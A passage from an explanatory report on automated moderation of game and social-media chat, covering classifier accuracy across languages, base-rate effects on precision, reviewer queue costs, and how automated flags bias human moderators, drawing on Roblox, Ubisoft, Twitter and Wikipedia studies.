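| Portuguese | 48.1% | 33.0% |
| Russian | 38.8% | 45.2% |
| French | 36.3% | 45.3% |
| Japanese | 19.1% | not tested |

These figures are rough, because one person per language checked only 450 lines from each game. The Japanese lines were mostly machine-like translations or deliberate attempts to confuse the system, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about ordinary Japanese players. Still, the classifier did noticeably better on one game than on the other in Portuguese and Russian, so an operator can't assume that a language's result in one game will hold in another.

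The training data may also have left out many of the hardest cases. Ubisoft had little labelled game chat in these languages, so the team collected 15 sets of texts that people had already labelled, largely from social media, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to label them again. They kept a text only if the model and the original label agreed on whether it was toxic. This gave them clear examples but discarded between 10% and 69% of each set. A model and a person are especially likely to label sarcasm, quotations and friendly insults differently, so the classifier was probably trained on too few of them. The researchers wanted human moderators to review the discarded texts later.

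The gap between languages is widest where Roblox has turned chat off because it can't moderate Arabic. In English, according to the manager whom The National quoted on 22 November 2026, the company could detect up to 98% of attempts to share personal information. That is his own estimate, and it doesn't mean that Roblox understands 98% of English conversations. Phone numbers and email addresses have recognisable patterns, which makes them much easier to find than a threat or a joke. (He also put Roblox's traffic at 6.5 million messages a day, about a thousandth of the company's published figure, so he probably meant billions.)

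Roblox had given a fuller explanation of the shutdown in June. Ibrahim (2026), in *حسابات جديدة للأطفال تربط المحتوى والتواصل بالعمر الحقيقي*, reported that the company had seven reasons for keeping some chat features off in most of the Middle East. Four were technical, including the number of Arabic dialects and differences in linguistic and cultural context. Roblox promised to restore chat once its Arabic moderation was as good as its English moderation. Five months later, chat was still off in the United Arab Emirates. Moza Al Shoomi of the UAE Child Protection Association told The National that companies should test their safety measures in Arabic and its dialects before they let children chat.

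An operator that leaves chat on without a good classifier for a language has to choose between missing more violations and flagging more harmless messages, and either choice harms the players who speak that language.

### What happened on the screen

Even from a perfect transcript, the reviewer would not have learned about Sam's castle. Reviewers who see only the chat can also miss harm that happens in the game. A player who knocks down a classmate's house every evening may write nothing worse than "oops", which a text classifier will not flag.

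Text also lacks tone of voice. "Nice shot" is a compliment if the player hit the target and sarcasm if they missed, but the text alone doesn't show which. A recording might settle this if the players were using voice chat, and so might the game's record of where the shot went.

The Roblox audit contains an example of lost game events. In the exchange about the address, one player gave a number and described two cars, then added that one of them wasn't there just then. The researchers treated this as a child disclosing where they lived. They may well be right, and a moderator should look into such a message. But two of the four games in the audit, Brookhaven RP and Berry Avenue RP, are role-play games set in towns where players have houses and drive cars. If the conversation took place in one of them, the house may have been imaginary, like Sam's castle.

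The researchers had filmed the screen, so the house might have been in the picture. But because the moving scenery confused the text-recognition software, they cropped the images to the chat window and suppressed the background where necessary.

### What more context gains and costs

Hartmann and colleagues' audit offers some evidence that longer texts are easier to judge. It included one collection of comments averaging about 48 words and another of short posts. The table gives the share of harmless texts that each service flagged and the share of hateful texts it missed.

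| Service | Long: harmless flagged | Long: hateful missed | Short: harmless flagged | Short: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Jigsaw | 3.3% | 20.9% | 42.3% | 20.6% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 41.1% | 8.9% |

All five services flagged a far larger share of the short harmless texts than of the long ones. However, OpenAI's and Microsoft's services missed a smaller share of the short hateful posts than of the long ones. The two collections also came from different places and had different labels, so length can't explain all the differences. A fair test of how much conversational context helps would give the same model the same messages with and without the lines around them. Fuchs and colleagues always included the previous ten seconds of Twitch chat, which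 was probably wise, but they therefore can't say how much those seconds helped.

Adding examples to a model's prompt can help somewhat. The Roblox auditors first gave gpt-oss-120b only written instructions, and its precision was 26%. When they added short pieces of chat, including some that models had misjudged, precision rose to about 32%, while recall fell from 73% to 71%. This was a useful improvement that required only a longer prompt, but most of the flags were still wrong.

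In an English-language experiment, Yang and colleagues put a marker identifying the game in front of the chat, but it helped little. The average macro F1 rose from 42.48% to 43.16%, less than the usual variation between training runs. When they withheld the game's identity after training, the score was still 43.03%. Training one model on both games together had helped more, raising the score from 40.82% to 42.48%. The marker's practical advantage is that Ubisoft can maintain one model instead of one per game. Ubisoft says the system identifies an average of 50 players per game per day whose behaviour deserves a sanction, but it doesn't say how many others the system wrongly flags.

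The name of the game can at best help a model infer the vocabulary, not who built a castle or who flooded whose mine. None of these experiments gave a model that information, so the benefit of the game's own records, which would matter most in Sam's case, is still unmeasured. It could be large for messages about houses, fires and killing, but close to nothing for racist abuse, which is abusive whatever is happening in the match.

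Context also takes computing power. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen report that a small classifier needs less than 10 milliseconds per message on an ordinary processor, while a large language model takes 700 to 1,100 milliseconds over the internet. Retrieving similar old messages as examples for the language model adds only about 20 milliseconds. At 10 milliseconds per message, Roblox's 6.1 billion messages a day would require roughly 700 processors running constantly.

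Fuchs and colleagues needed 306 hours on four powerful graphics cards to label their 20.2 million messages using the preceding ten seconds of chat as context. At the same speed, Roblox's daily traffic would occupy about 15,000 such cards around the clock. A company with good engineers and newer hardware could surely manage with fewer, but the estimate helps explain why operators give most messages to a small classifier and send only a selection to a larger model.

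A longer window makes this worse if the software checks it every time someone writes. With a window of 50 messages, the model could end up reading each message 50 times. The Roblox auditors avoided this by cutting the chat into separate blocks, at the risk of splitting a conversation in the wrong place. They recommend judging whole conversations but concede that doing so for everybody may be unsustainable with millions of users.

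Players lose more privacy as the window grows. To read two years of Sam and Lee's jokes, an operator has to keep two years of private messages, much longer than the 30 days Fortnite allows. It might also have to keep records of who plays with whom and what they do in the game. If a case then reaches a reviewer, a stranger sees much more than one joke about a fire, and voice recordings would reveal even more.

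The Roblox auditors used only models they could run on their own machines, because they didn't want to send children's chat to another company. They cite this ethical concern in explaining their modest results. An operator that buys a stronger model as an online service may get better answers, but each request sends part of a private conversation to the supplier.

To save computing power, the auditors suggest using the slow, careful model only for users whose messages Roblox has already filtered more than a certain number of times. This fits their finding that a few users send most of the harmful material, and it would spare everyone else the closer scrutiny. But it would also subject a player whose dialect keeps triggering the filter to that scrutiny. The slower model might correct each new false flag, but only by processing much more of what the player writes to friends.

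## How many flags are wrong when offences are rare

If an offence were rare enough, even a very accurate classifier of game chat would flag more innocent players than guilty ones. Nearly all conversations are harmless, so wrongly flagging even a small fraction of them can produce more false flags than there are real offences.

### Deriving precision from the base rate

Precision depends on recall, r, and on two other numbers. The base rate, b, is the share of conversations that break the rule, and the false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless conversations that the system flags by mistake. The system therefore flags a share b × r of all conversations correctly and a share (1 − b) × f wrongly, which gives:

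precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose players have 1,000,000 conversations and 1,000 of them break the rule. A classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 900 of the violations and 9,990 of the other 999,000 conversations. Only 900 of its 10,890 flags are right, a precision of about 8.3%, although it has sorted about 99% of all conversations correctly.

The example is invented, but the 1% is not unusually harsh, since Roblox reports the same rate for its voice classifier.

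The next table keeps the recall and the false-positive rate fixed and changes only how common the offence is.

| Conversations that break the rule | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Profanity probably belongs near the top of this table and grooming near the bottom, or below its last row. The number of wrong flags hardly changes from row to row, while the number of correct flags falls almost to zero. The same software could therefore satisfy staff who deal with swearing and be nearly useless, on its own, to staff who look for groomers. A single precision figure for all of an operator's chat moderation would mostly reflect how well it detects profanity.

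Precision depends far more on the false-positive rate than on the share of violations caught. At a base rate of 0.1%, catching every violation would raise precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, roughly the base rate. For nine in ten to be right, it would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one mistake in every 10,000 harmless conversations.

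Published test scores can hide this, because researchers often test on collections that contain a lot of abuse. The best model in Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen's comparison was DistilBERT, a small transformer that they trained further on Dota 2 chat. It reached 95.4% precision and 91.8% recall on messages of which about 45% were toxic. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 3.6%. If the model kept that rate and its recall where only one message in 1,000 was toxic, its precision would be about 2.5%. GPT-4's 82.9% would shrink to about 1% in the same way. Real chat might contain fewer borderline messages than the test did, which would help, but the original precision figures would still be far too optimistic. (Even in the Roblox audit, where about one conversation in seven was unsafe, only 31% of the model's flags were right.)

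### What the queue costs

At 60 seconds per flag, the 10,890 flags take about 182 hours to review, which is enough work for 23 people each working an eight-hour shift without a break. They spend about 167 of those hours on conversations that broke no rule. At 20 seconds per flag, the review takes about 61 hours, or eight people's shifts.

Estimates of this workload can be badly wrong. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen suggest that on a platform with 100,000 messages a day, software could settle about 80,000 and leave 20,000 borderline ones for people, because their fast classifier is 80.8% accurate. But the number of borderline messages depends on the thresholds, not on the accuracy. The remaining 19.2% are the classifier's mistakes, which the software can't set aside for review because it can't identify them. Many will be messages it classified with high confidence.

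An operator with more flags than its reviewers can check can raise the threshold for flagging. Suppose this cuts the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.05% and recall from 90% to 50%. The queue shrinks to about 1,000 flags, half of them correct, which take about 17 hours to review at a minute each. But the software now misses 500 violations instead of 100. That may be acceptable for insults, but for grooming it means 400 more cases never reach a reviewer.

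Hiring more reviewers avoids those extra misses, but the cost grows with the traffic. If Roblox's 6.1 billion daily messages formed conversations of 50 messages each, and the invented rates applied, the software would raise about 1.3 million flags a day. Reviewing each flag for a minute would take roughly 2,800 eight-hour shifts. That is far fewer people than it would take to read everything, but still a large workforce for one rule.

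The operator can also rank the queue so that people read the most suspicious cases first. In 61 hours, at a minute per case, they would read a third of the 10,890 flags. A good ranking would put most of the 900 real violations in that third. But dropping the remaining flags would add to the missed violations, and acting on them without review would punish mostly innocent players.

Shortening each review is the least visible choice, because it changes neither the software's precision nor its recall. A reviewer can read Sam's ten words in 20 seconds but would hardly have time to look up the castle too. Because so many of the cases are innocent, even slightly less careful reviews can penalise many more innocent players. If reviewers wrongly confirmed one harmless case in 20, they would penalise about 500 innocent players alongside at most 900 offenders.

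### A day of hate speech on Twitter

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* tested these trade-offs on posts where the offence was as rare as it is in ordinary use, though the posts were public tweets rather than private game chat. The researchers drew samples totalling 540,000 tweets from all 375 million posted publicly in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. The samples covered eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and four countries where English dominated on Twitter (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet according to Twitter's policy on hateful conduct.

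Across the eight languages, an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. The study summarises the trade-off as average precision, which averages a model's precision over different levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that ranks tweets at random scores about the base rate. The best model for each language scored from 0.02 in Turkish to 0.31 in French. In English it scored 0.11, even though English has more training data than almost any other language.

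The models did better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful ones were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. At the average base rate, a million tweets would include about 2,900 hateful ones, and the top 32,000 would contain about 1,450 of them. A reviewer reading those 32,000 would find one hateful tweet in about 22, compared with one in 345 when reading at random, but would still spend most of their time on tweets that weren't hateful.

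In the simulated review team, software ranked tweets by both how hateful they seemed and how many likes, replies and shares they got in their first ten minutes. Moderators worked down the list for eight hours a day at 100 tweets an hour, or 36 seconds each, and three moderators judged every tweet. One moderator could therefore make 800 judgements a day, enough to decide about 267 tweets.

The simulation used the staff numbers Twitter had reported, adjusted for the share of work that concerned hate speech. With that many moderators, the team prevented only 24.5% of exposure to hate on average across six languages. The English, French and German teams noticeably reduced exposure, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese tweets remained almost unmoderated. The next table shows how many full-time positions would be needed in all eight languages to meet two more ambitious goals.

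| Reviewers per tweet | Tweets per hour for each reviewer | To prevent 80% of exposure | To review 80% of hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 21,665 | 26,654 |
| 3 | 200 | 10,832 | 13,327 |
| 1 | 100 | 7,222 | 8,885 |
| 1 | 200 | 3,611 | 4,442 |

The researchers conclude that platforms can afford much better moderation. Preventing 80% of exposure to hate would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue in wages for English alone and 7.9% for all eight languages, compared with a maximum fine of 10% of turnover under Britain's Online Safety Act. This is good evidence against the excuse that the volume makes human review impossible, but weaker evidence that review can be both cheap and accurate, because the simulation assumes that reviewers deal correctly with every hateful tweet they see, at any speed. That assumption is the only reason that moving from the first row of the table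 to the last saves five-sixths of the labour with no loss of accuracy. The researchers chose three reviewers per tweet for their main estimate because their own labellers had agreed only moderately.

Some of the savings also wouldn't carry over to private chat. About two-thirds of the hateful tweets got no reaction in the first ten minutes, and 11% of the hateful tweets got 80% of all reactions. A platform can therefore prevent much of the exposure by finding the few tweets that spread. A direct message between two players usually has one reader, so the operator can't use audience size to choose what to review. The last column of the table is probably the better guide for private chat. An operator could still rank messages by how serious the harm would be, but it would first have to decide how many insults are as bad as one threat.

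### Choosing cases for a full queue

Some cases are more worth a reviewer's time than others, and the best choice of which to review changes as the queue fills up. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, modelled this as three decisions made by software. When a post arrives, the software provisionally keeps or removes it, then decides whether to also send it to human reviewers. Whenever a reviewer is free, the software chooses which waiting post they see next.

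In the model, letting software decide everything works badly because nobody corrects its mistakes. Sending every post to review also works badly when posts arrive twice as fast as people can handle them, because the queue grows until reviewers reach most posts only after users have stopped reading them. Platforms typically send people the posts whose scores fall between two fixed thresholds, regardless of how long the queue is. This sends reviewers too many posts on a busy evening and leaves them idle on a quiet morning, while the software makes mistakes they could have corrected.

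Lykouris and Weng's rule compares the harm a review could prevent with the congestion it would add. For each kind of post, the software estimates the expected loss per hour from keeping it up and from removing it, and provisionally does whichever costs less. It multiplies that smaller loss by the number of hours the post will matter, then by a weight set in advance. It sends the post to review if the result is at least the number of similar posts already waiting:

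weight × expected loss per hour × hours ≥ similar posts in the queue

Suppose a message like Sam's has a 5% chance of being a real threat. Ignoring a real threat does 100 units of harm an hour, and silencing an innocent player does 2. The expected harm is then 5 units an hour for doing nothing (5% of 100) and 1.9 for silencing Sam (95% of 2), so the software silences him for now, even though he is probably innocent. If the case matters for 24 hours, the expected harm of silencing him is 45.6 units. Multiplying that by a weight of 0.1 gives 4.56, so the case goes to review if no more than four similar ones are waiting. An insult that people will forget when the match ends in ten minutes would have a much lower value and might go to review only when no similar insult was waiting.

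In this system, a case qualifies for review only if its score is doubtful and a wrong decision would do a lot of harm or last a long time. On a crowded evening, however, Sam's case might go unreviewed because of the fifth player ahead of him in the queue, and his provisional penalty would then stand. An operator that used this rule for account penalties would need to count wrongly silencing a player as a serious harm, or let the provisional decision favour the player.

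The mathematical result is that the rule's losses grow much more slowly than those of the two extreme policies as posts stay relevant for longer. They grow with the square root of that time, while the losses of the extreme policies can grow in direct proportion to it. (The losses are measured against an ideal schedule in which review causes no delay.)

The basic rule assumes that the typical harm of each kind of post is already known. When the software has to learn this from reviewers' decisions, it can't learn about kinds of posts that reviewers never see. In one of the paper's examples, 95% of videos are harmful, but text posts always form the longer queue, so reviewers never see a video. With no decisions to learn from, the software keeps every video up. The solution is to reserve one place at the front of the queue for a post whose review would give the software the most information.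 A game operator could face the same problem with a new grooming tactic if reviewers spent all their time on profanity.

Better scheduling can't make up for a serious shortage of reviewers. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), another mathematical model of a congested review team, identifies a minimum capacity below which no policy can maintain the safety standard without an endlessly growing queue. If the standard requires people to check 120 cases an hour and they can check only 100, the backlog grows by 20 every hour, whatever order they work in. The same model supports lowering the threshold for a while when the classifier becomes less reliable, accepting a longer queue to reduce some of the risk. This can work only if reviewers have enough spare time later to clear the backlog.

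Lykouris and Weng also assume that a reviewer always discovers the truth about a post. In Sam's case, a reviewer can do this only if they can find out about the castle.

### Adding history and other signals

Defenders of automated flagging can reply that no sensible operator would act on a single score from a single conversation. It would also consider the account's history, the players' ages, previous reports or a second model. This is the best answer to the base-rate problem, because a further check can greatly increase precision. Suppose a second check with the same recall and false-positive rate examines the 10,890 flags. It confirms 810 of the 900 correct flags and only about 100 of the 9,990 wrong ones, so precision rises from 8.3% to 89%.

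The jump in precision depends on the two checks making their mistakes independently. If both misread talk of burning castles, the second will confirm many of the first one's mistakes. If it confirms half of the wrong flags instead of 1%, precision rises only to 14%. Two language models reading the same ten words are likely to share mistakes. The game's record of who built what would provide new information, and so might a recording of Sam laughing.

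Requiring two positive results also increases the number of missed violations, from 100 to 190 in the example. A second check based on a player's history would be more likely to miss someone who makes one serious threat and has no earlier record. History is more useful for grooming, which usually takes several conversations, but only if the offender keeps the same account instead of opening a new one for each child.

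Adding up flags can make matters worse. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an innocent player who has 200 conversations in a year has an 87% chance of at least one false flag, if the mistakes are independent. The system therefore has to account for how often an account's conversations look suspicious, not only whether any did. But mistakes often recur with the same player. If Sam and Lee joke about fire every week, a system that counts flags will keep raising their risk score, while one that took their history into account would lower it.

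Figures from the Twitter study suggest how much an account's history might help, although the researchers collected them to check why Twitter had suspended people. They scored the other tweets that the same users had posted that day. The software marked on average about 27% of those tweets as hateful for users whose labelled tweet was hateful, and about 11% for comparable users whose labelled tweet was neutral. A signal about two and a half times as common among offenders would raise the example's precision only from 8.3% to about 18%, even if it were independent of the first score. A longer history might do better than a single day. The researchers expect richer context to reduce the staff needed, but they didn't measure by how much.

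Unity's *Taking aim at disruptive behavior in Rogue Company* credits Hi-Rez, the studio that made the shooter, with cutting false positives by 90% after it adjusted Safe Voice, Unity's tool for analysing what players say and their tone of voice. The same cut across the million conversations would leave 999 wrong flags and raise precision to 47%, if recall stayed at 90%.

This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it gives neither the original number of false positives nor the number of violations that the new settings miss. Part of the improvement may also have come from changing what counted as toxic. Tony Jones, a lead producer at Hi-Rez, explained that profanity had at first raised a session's toxicity score, although most of those incidents gave moderators nothing to act on. It is sensible to ignore swearing that the studio doesn't intend to punish, and false positives had led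 to appeals and more work for Jones's team. The software had found toxic moments in more than 10,000 of the 18,000 sessions it analysed in the first months. When more than half of sessions contain something to flag, a drop in false positives reveals very little about how the tool would perform on an offence that occurs once in 1,000 conversations.

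## Whether reviewers catch wrong flags

In the example of a million conversations, the software flagged 900 real violations and 9,990 innocent conversations. If reviewers dismiss nearly all the wrong flags, the software's low precision means that the operator pays more in wages and players lose some privacy. If reviewers tend to defer to the software, accepting flags without judging each case independently, thousands of innocent players lose access to chat or their accounts. Psychologists call the general form of this tendency automation bias.

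### How reviewers' mistakes become penalties

The share of penalties that fall on innocent players depends on the precision of the flags, p, on the share of right flags that reviewers uphold, c, and on the share of wrong flags that they uphold, w:

wrong share of penalties = (1 − p) × w / (p × c + (1 − p) × w)

Suppose reviewers uphold 95% of the right flags and 10% of the wrong ones. They then penalise 855 offenders and 999 innocent players, so about 54% of the penalties are wrong. If they uphold only 1% of the wrong flags, they penalise about 100 innocent players, and the share of wrong penalties falls to about 10%. In the next table, the number of penalised offenders stays at 855.

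| Wrong flags upheld | Innocent players penalised | Wrong share of penalties | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,995 | 85% | 54% |
| 10% | 999 | 54% | 90% |
| 5% | 500 | 37% | 95% |
| 1% | 100 | 10% | 99% |

The last column can mislead in the same way as a classifier's overall accuracy. Reviewers in the second row decide 90% of cases correctly, but more than half of the players they penalise are innocent. An operator therefore has to count wrongly upheld flags separately from wrongly dismissed ones. It can count the wrongly upheld ones only if somebody discovers the facts that clear the player, such as Sam's castle.

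### How a flag influences a reviewer

A flag can act as an anchor, a first estimate that pulls later judgements towards it. If Sam's case opens with the label "threat of violence, 94%", the reviewer starts by assuming there is a threat and looks for reasons to drop that assumption. Without the label, the same reviewer might have started by seeing two sixteen-year-olds chatting about a game.

Flags also affect what reviewers read. If the screen highlights "burning it down tonight", the reviewer reads those words first and may not read much else. The highlight can't show that "it" is Sam's castle in the game. Highlighting does help in a long grooming conversation, where a few telling questions are scattered among hundreds of ordinary lines.

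Explanations of a flag often have the same weakness. From a list of the words behind a score, a reviewer can see why the software flagged the message, but not whether the flag was correct. Such lists misled some participants in Lai and colleagues' experiment. Sam's reviewer would learn more from a note that the software had not checked the game's records.

The reasons that come with a suggestion can still change a reviewer's mind. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) had 50 people judge real disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. Some participants decided alone, while others saw suggestions that the researchers had prepared from real moderators' judgements but presented as an AI's. People who decided alone showed five biases in favour of the more powerful side. The suggestions weakened or removed most of these biases but strengthened one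 and introduced another. Reasons for not supporting the opposing side could move participants towards the weaker side.

Reasons to doubt a flag might also weaken its anchoring effect. For example, a note on Sam's case could say that players in this game can burn buildings. But Li and colleagues used only high-quality suggestions, so their experiment can't show what moderators do when a wrong flag comes with good-sounding reasons.

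Reviewers also take a flag as a sign of what their employer expects. The company chose the software, and a reviewer who keeps overruling it may worry about looking careless. Speed targets and pay also put pressure on reviewers. Office procedure can further discourage them from overruling the software. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, software that Catalan prisons use to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. An official who changes its rating needs a second person to validate the change, so agreeing is easier.

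Officials reportedly disagreed with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, even though only 18% of the inmates it rated high-risk went on to reoffend. These figures don't prove that officials deferred to the tool, because the 3.2% presumably covers low ratings as well as high ones, and officials may have been right to accept most of the low ones. A game operator could still make upholding a ban take more work than dismissing a flag, by requiring a second signature only for the ban.

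Besides accepting wrong flags, people who rely on software can overlook problems it failed to flag, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. Suppose a third player in Sam and Lee's group chat asks Lee for pictures, and the software doesn't flag the request. A reviewer who looks only at what was flagged may correctly conclude that Sam was joking and close the case without noticing the request.

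### Judging before seeing the flag

If the flag works as an anchor, reviewers should do better when they judge the case before seeing the flag. Agudo and colleagues tested this with mock criminal cases. In their first experiment, 150 people from Spain, not recruited for legal expertise, each judged a homicide, a case of threats and a trespass. Each case had seven witness statements, which either all pointed towards guilt or all pointed towards innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

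One group saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other group gave their own judgement before seeing the rating and confirming or changing it. Reversing the order is a small change, but when the AI was wrong, 66% of the people who had not yet seen its rating judged the case correctly, compared with 37% of those who had.

Writing down the right answer first did not reliably protect people from wrong advice. After the people who had judged first saw the wrong rating, only 43% of them answered correctly, compared with 34% of the other group. The difference was too small to rule out chance.

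Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the AI's wrong rating, and 58 chose the correct one. The scale had three options, so the remaining 67 must have chosen "medium". The wrong advice had probably turned a clear case into a doubtful one for them. In a game, a reviewer who doesn't believe in the threat but is reluctant to dismiss it might give Sam a warning or a three-day chat ban. An operator that looked only at permanent bans would miss this kind of influence.

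In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries rated the probability of guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers had removed the more ambiguous witness statements. The AI's rating was wrong in three cases. When the witnesses in these cases pointed to innocence, people who had not seen the AI's rating gave an average of 18, and those who had seen it gave 28. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. Once both groups had seen the ratings, about 30% of each got all three cases right.

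Seeing the AI's rating first could also help when the rating was right. In the first experiment, 63% of the people who saw it first judged both of the other cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged before seeing it. The larger second experiment found no reliable such benefit, so hiding the flag at first may reduce accuracy only slightly.

These results favour keeping the reviewer's first judgement rather than letting them revise it after seeing the flag. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person should decide first, the software should offer a second opinion, and someone else should settle any disagreement. In Sam's case, one reviewer would read the conversation without a label and record a decision, and a colleague would step in only if that decision differed from the flag. With 9,990 wrong flags, however, good first reviewers would disagree with the software nearly all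 the time, so the colleague would have to read almost as many conversations as they did.

A reviewer working through a queue of flagged chat also knows that the software flagged every case in it, even if the score and category are hidden. To conceal this, the operator would have to mix in conversations that the software had not flagged. Adding an equal number would double the work and show a stranger another 10,890 private conversations. Mixing in cases that other reviewers have already cleared would still add work, but it wouldn't expose any more conversations. For a short message like Sam's, it seems sensible to hide the score and category until the reviewer has decided, but in a long grooming case the reviewer may need the highlighted lines to find anything.

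### Flags on Wikipedia

Wikipedia offers evidence from real moderation on a large scale, although its moderators are volunteers who judge article edits, not chat. A tool called RCFilters colours recent edits to mark them as "maybe damaging", "likely damaging" or "very likely damaging". Anyone can revert (undo) a bad edit.

*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) studied the tool in 23 language editions. It compared edits that scored just above a threshold with edits just below it. These edits should be almost equally good, so a jump in reverts at the threshold is probably the effect of the flag.

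The jumps were large. In their estimates for the English edition, the chance of a revert rose from about 6% to 17% at the "maybe damaging" threshold, from 25% to 47% at "likely damaging", and from 73% to 80% at "very likely damaging". (Some editions had bots that reverted edits automatically at the highest threshold, so the last figure is the least reliable.)

These jumps could come from people deferring to the flags, but they could also come entirely from the flags drawing attention to edits, many of which would probably have gone unchecked otherwise. Reviewers at a game company open every case in their queue, so the part of the effect that comes from attention doesn't apply to them.

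To find out whether flags led to worse decisions, TeBlunthuis and colleagues measured the share of reverts that a third editor later undid. For unregistered users, this share fell slightly at the "likely damaging" threshold, from 3.08% to 2.81%, and also fell at the highest threshold, from 3.33% to 2.92%. There was no clear change at the lowest threshold, or at any threshold for registered users without a profile page. If moderators had followed the flags blindly, the share should have risen. But the third editor may have seen the same coloured mark and hesitated to contradict it.

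Flags can lead to more wrong penalties even when they make each penalty slightly more reliable, because moderators penalize flagged content more often. Near the "likely damaging" threshold, moderators reverted 33.5% of unregistered users' unflagged edits and 50.2% of their flagged ones. Given the shares of those reverts that a third editor undid, about 10 reverts were overturned per 1,000 unflagged edits and 14 per 1,000 flagged ones.

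Flags also led Wikipedia's moderators to treat registered and unregistered users more equally. Moderators tend to distrust unregistered users. Just below the "likely damaging" threshold, they reverted 33.5% of these users' edits but only 15.5% of registered users' edits. Just above it, the figures were 50.2% and 44.5%, so the gap shrank from 18 percentage points to about 6. The flags apparently drew attention to bad edits by registered users, whom moderators usually trusted.

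In another comparison, flags widened the gap instead. Among registered users, a missing profile page suggests a newcomer. At the "maybe damaging" threshold, reverts rose from 5.6% to 18.1% for users without a page, but only from 4% to 7.4% for users with one. A game reviewer might similarly trust an old account more than a new one, and on this evidence a flag could either reduce or increase that difference.

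Wang and Zhu (2022), in *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?*, examined the same tool in 17 of the editions and found much smaller effects. Across about four million edits, a "very likely" flag raised the chance of a revert by about three percentage points. At the lowest threshold, flags narrowed the gap between unregistered and registered users in small editions, widened it in medium-sized ones and made no detectable difference in large ones.

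The two studies may differ partly because Wikipedia changed its thresholds over time. TeBlunthuis and colleagues traced which threshold applied to each edit, while Wang and Zhu's formula has a single threshold for each filter in each edition. Comparing edits around an outdated threshold would hide part of the jump, but the size of this effect is uncertain.

Wang and Zhu also found that the weaker flags mattered less on articles that many people were editing. These editors probably knew the subject and were watching the page anyway. A game reviewer who knows that players build and burn castles may similarly rely less on the flag than one who has never played.

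### Messages the software didn't flag

A forum for young Australians, run by the mental health service ReachOut.com, provides some evidence on messages that software gives a low priority. *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* (Milne, McCabe and Calvo, 2019) reports a test of software that labelled each message on the forum green, amber, red or crisis. Moderators saw a list of the urgent messages that still needed a reply. The median time to answer a crisis message fell from 2 hours 23 minutes before the launch to 29 minutes after the moderators had been trained. New volunteers also joined at about that time, so the labels don't account for the whole drop.

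In the first months after the launch, the share of green messages that moderators answered fell from 34% to 22%, and the share of red messages they answered fell from 76% to 66%. Moderators no longer looking at messages the software rated safe could explain the first drop but not the second, so there must have been another cause. After the training, moderators answered 44% of the green messages and 80% of the red ones.

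Milne and colleagues warn that moderators who rely on the list may stop looking for urgent messages elsewhere, although they didn't measure how often this happened. They set the software to favour recall over precision and let forum members add urgent messages to the list themselves. In a game, players can do the same by reporting messages. An operator could also have people read a random sample of unflagged chat, if it is prepared to justify this to the players whose messages are read.

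The researchers also ran the software over four years of messages from before the launch. Moderators had answered 34% of the messages it labelled green, 65% of the amber, 76% of the red and 81% of the crisis messages. So moderators agreed with the software to a fair extent even before they could see its labels and defer to them. A game operator could make a similar comparison by running its flagging software on old player reports that people had decided without it, then checking whether agreement rises once reviewers can see the flags.

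### Professionals and deference

Professional reviewers might defer less to automated flags than the members of the public who take part in most experiments. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that did not find the bias tested experts on tasks suited to their work. In studies where experts did show the bias on familiar tasks, the evidence for it was much weaker.

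This is encouraging for the former investigators who review Sentinel's cases. The implications are less clear for outsourced reviewers who know the rules on threats well but have never played the game.

Even professionally trained moderators keep some ordinary biases, such as the tendency to believe a claim more after seeing it before. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, with 199 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs, mostly in India and the Philippines. The moderators first rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about Covid-19, half of them false. After an unrelated task, they judged the accuracy of those 16 and of 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones, and repetition had about the same effect on true and false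 headlines.

In a second test with 239 moderators, some were asked from the start to judge how accurate headlines were instead of how interesting. For them, repetition no longer made false headlines more believable. Lin and colleagues tested belief in news, not decisions about flagged messages, so the result is only indirect evidence about deference. It does suggest that the first question a reviewer sees matters. In Sam's case, "What does 'it' refer to?" would be a better first question than "Uphold or dismiss?"

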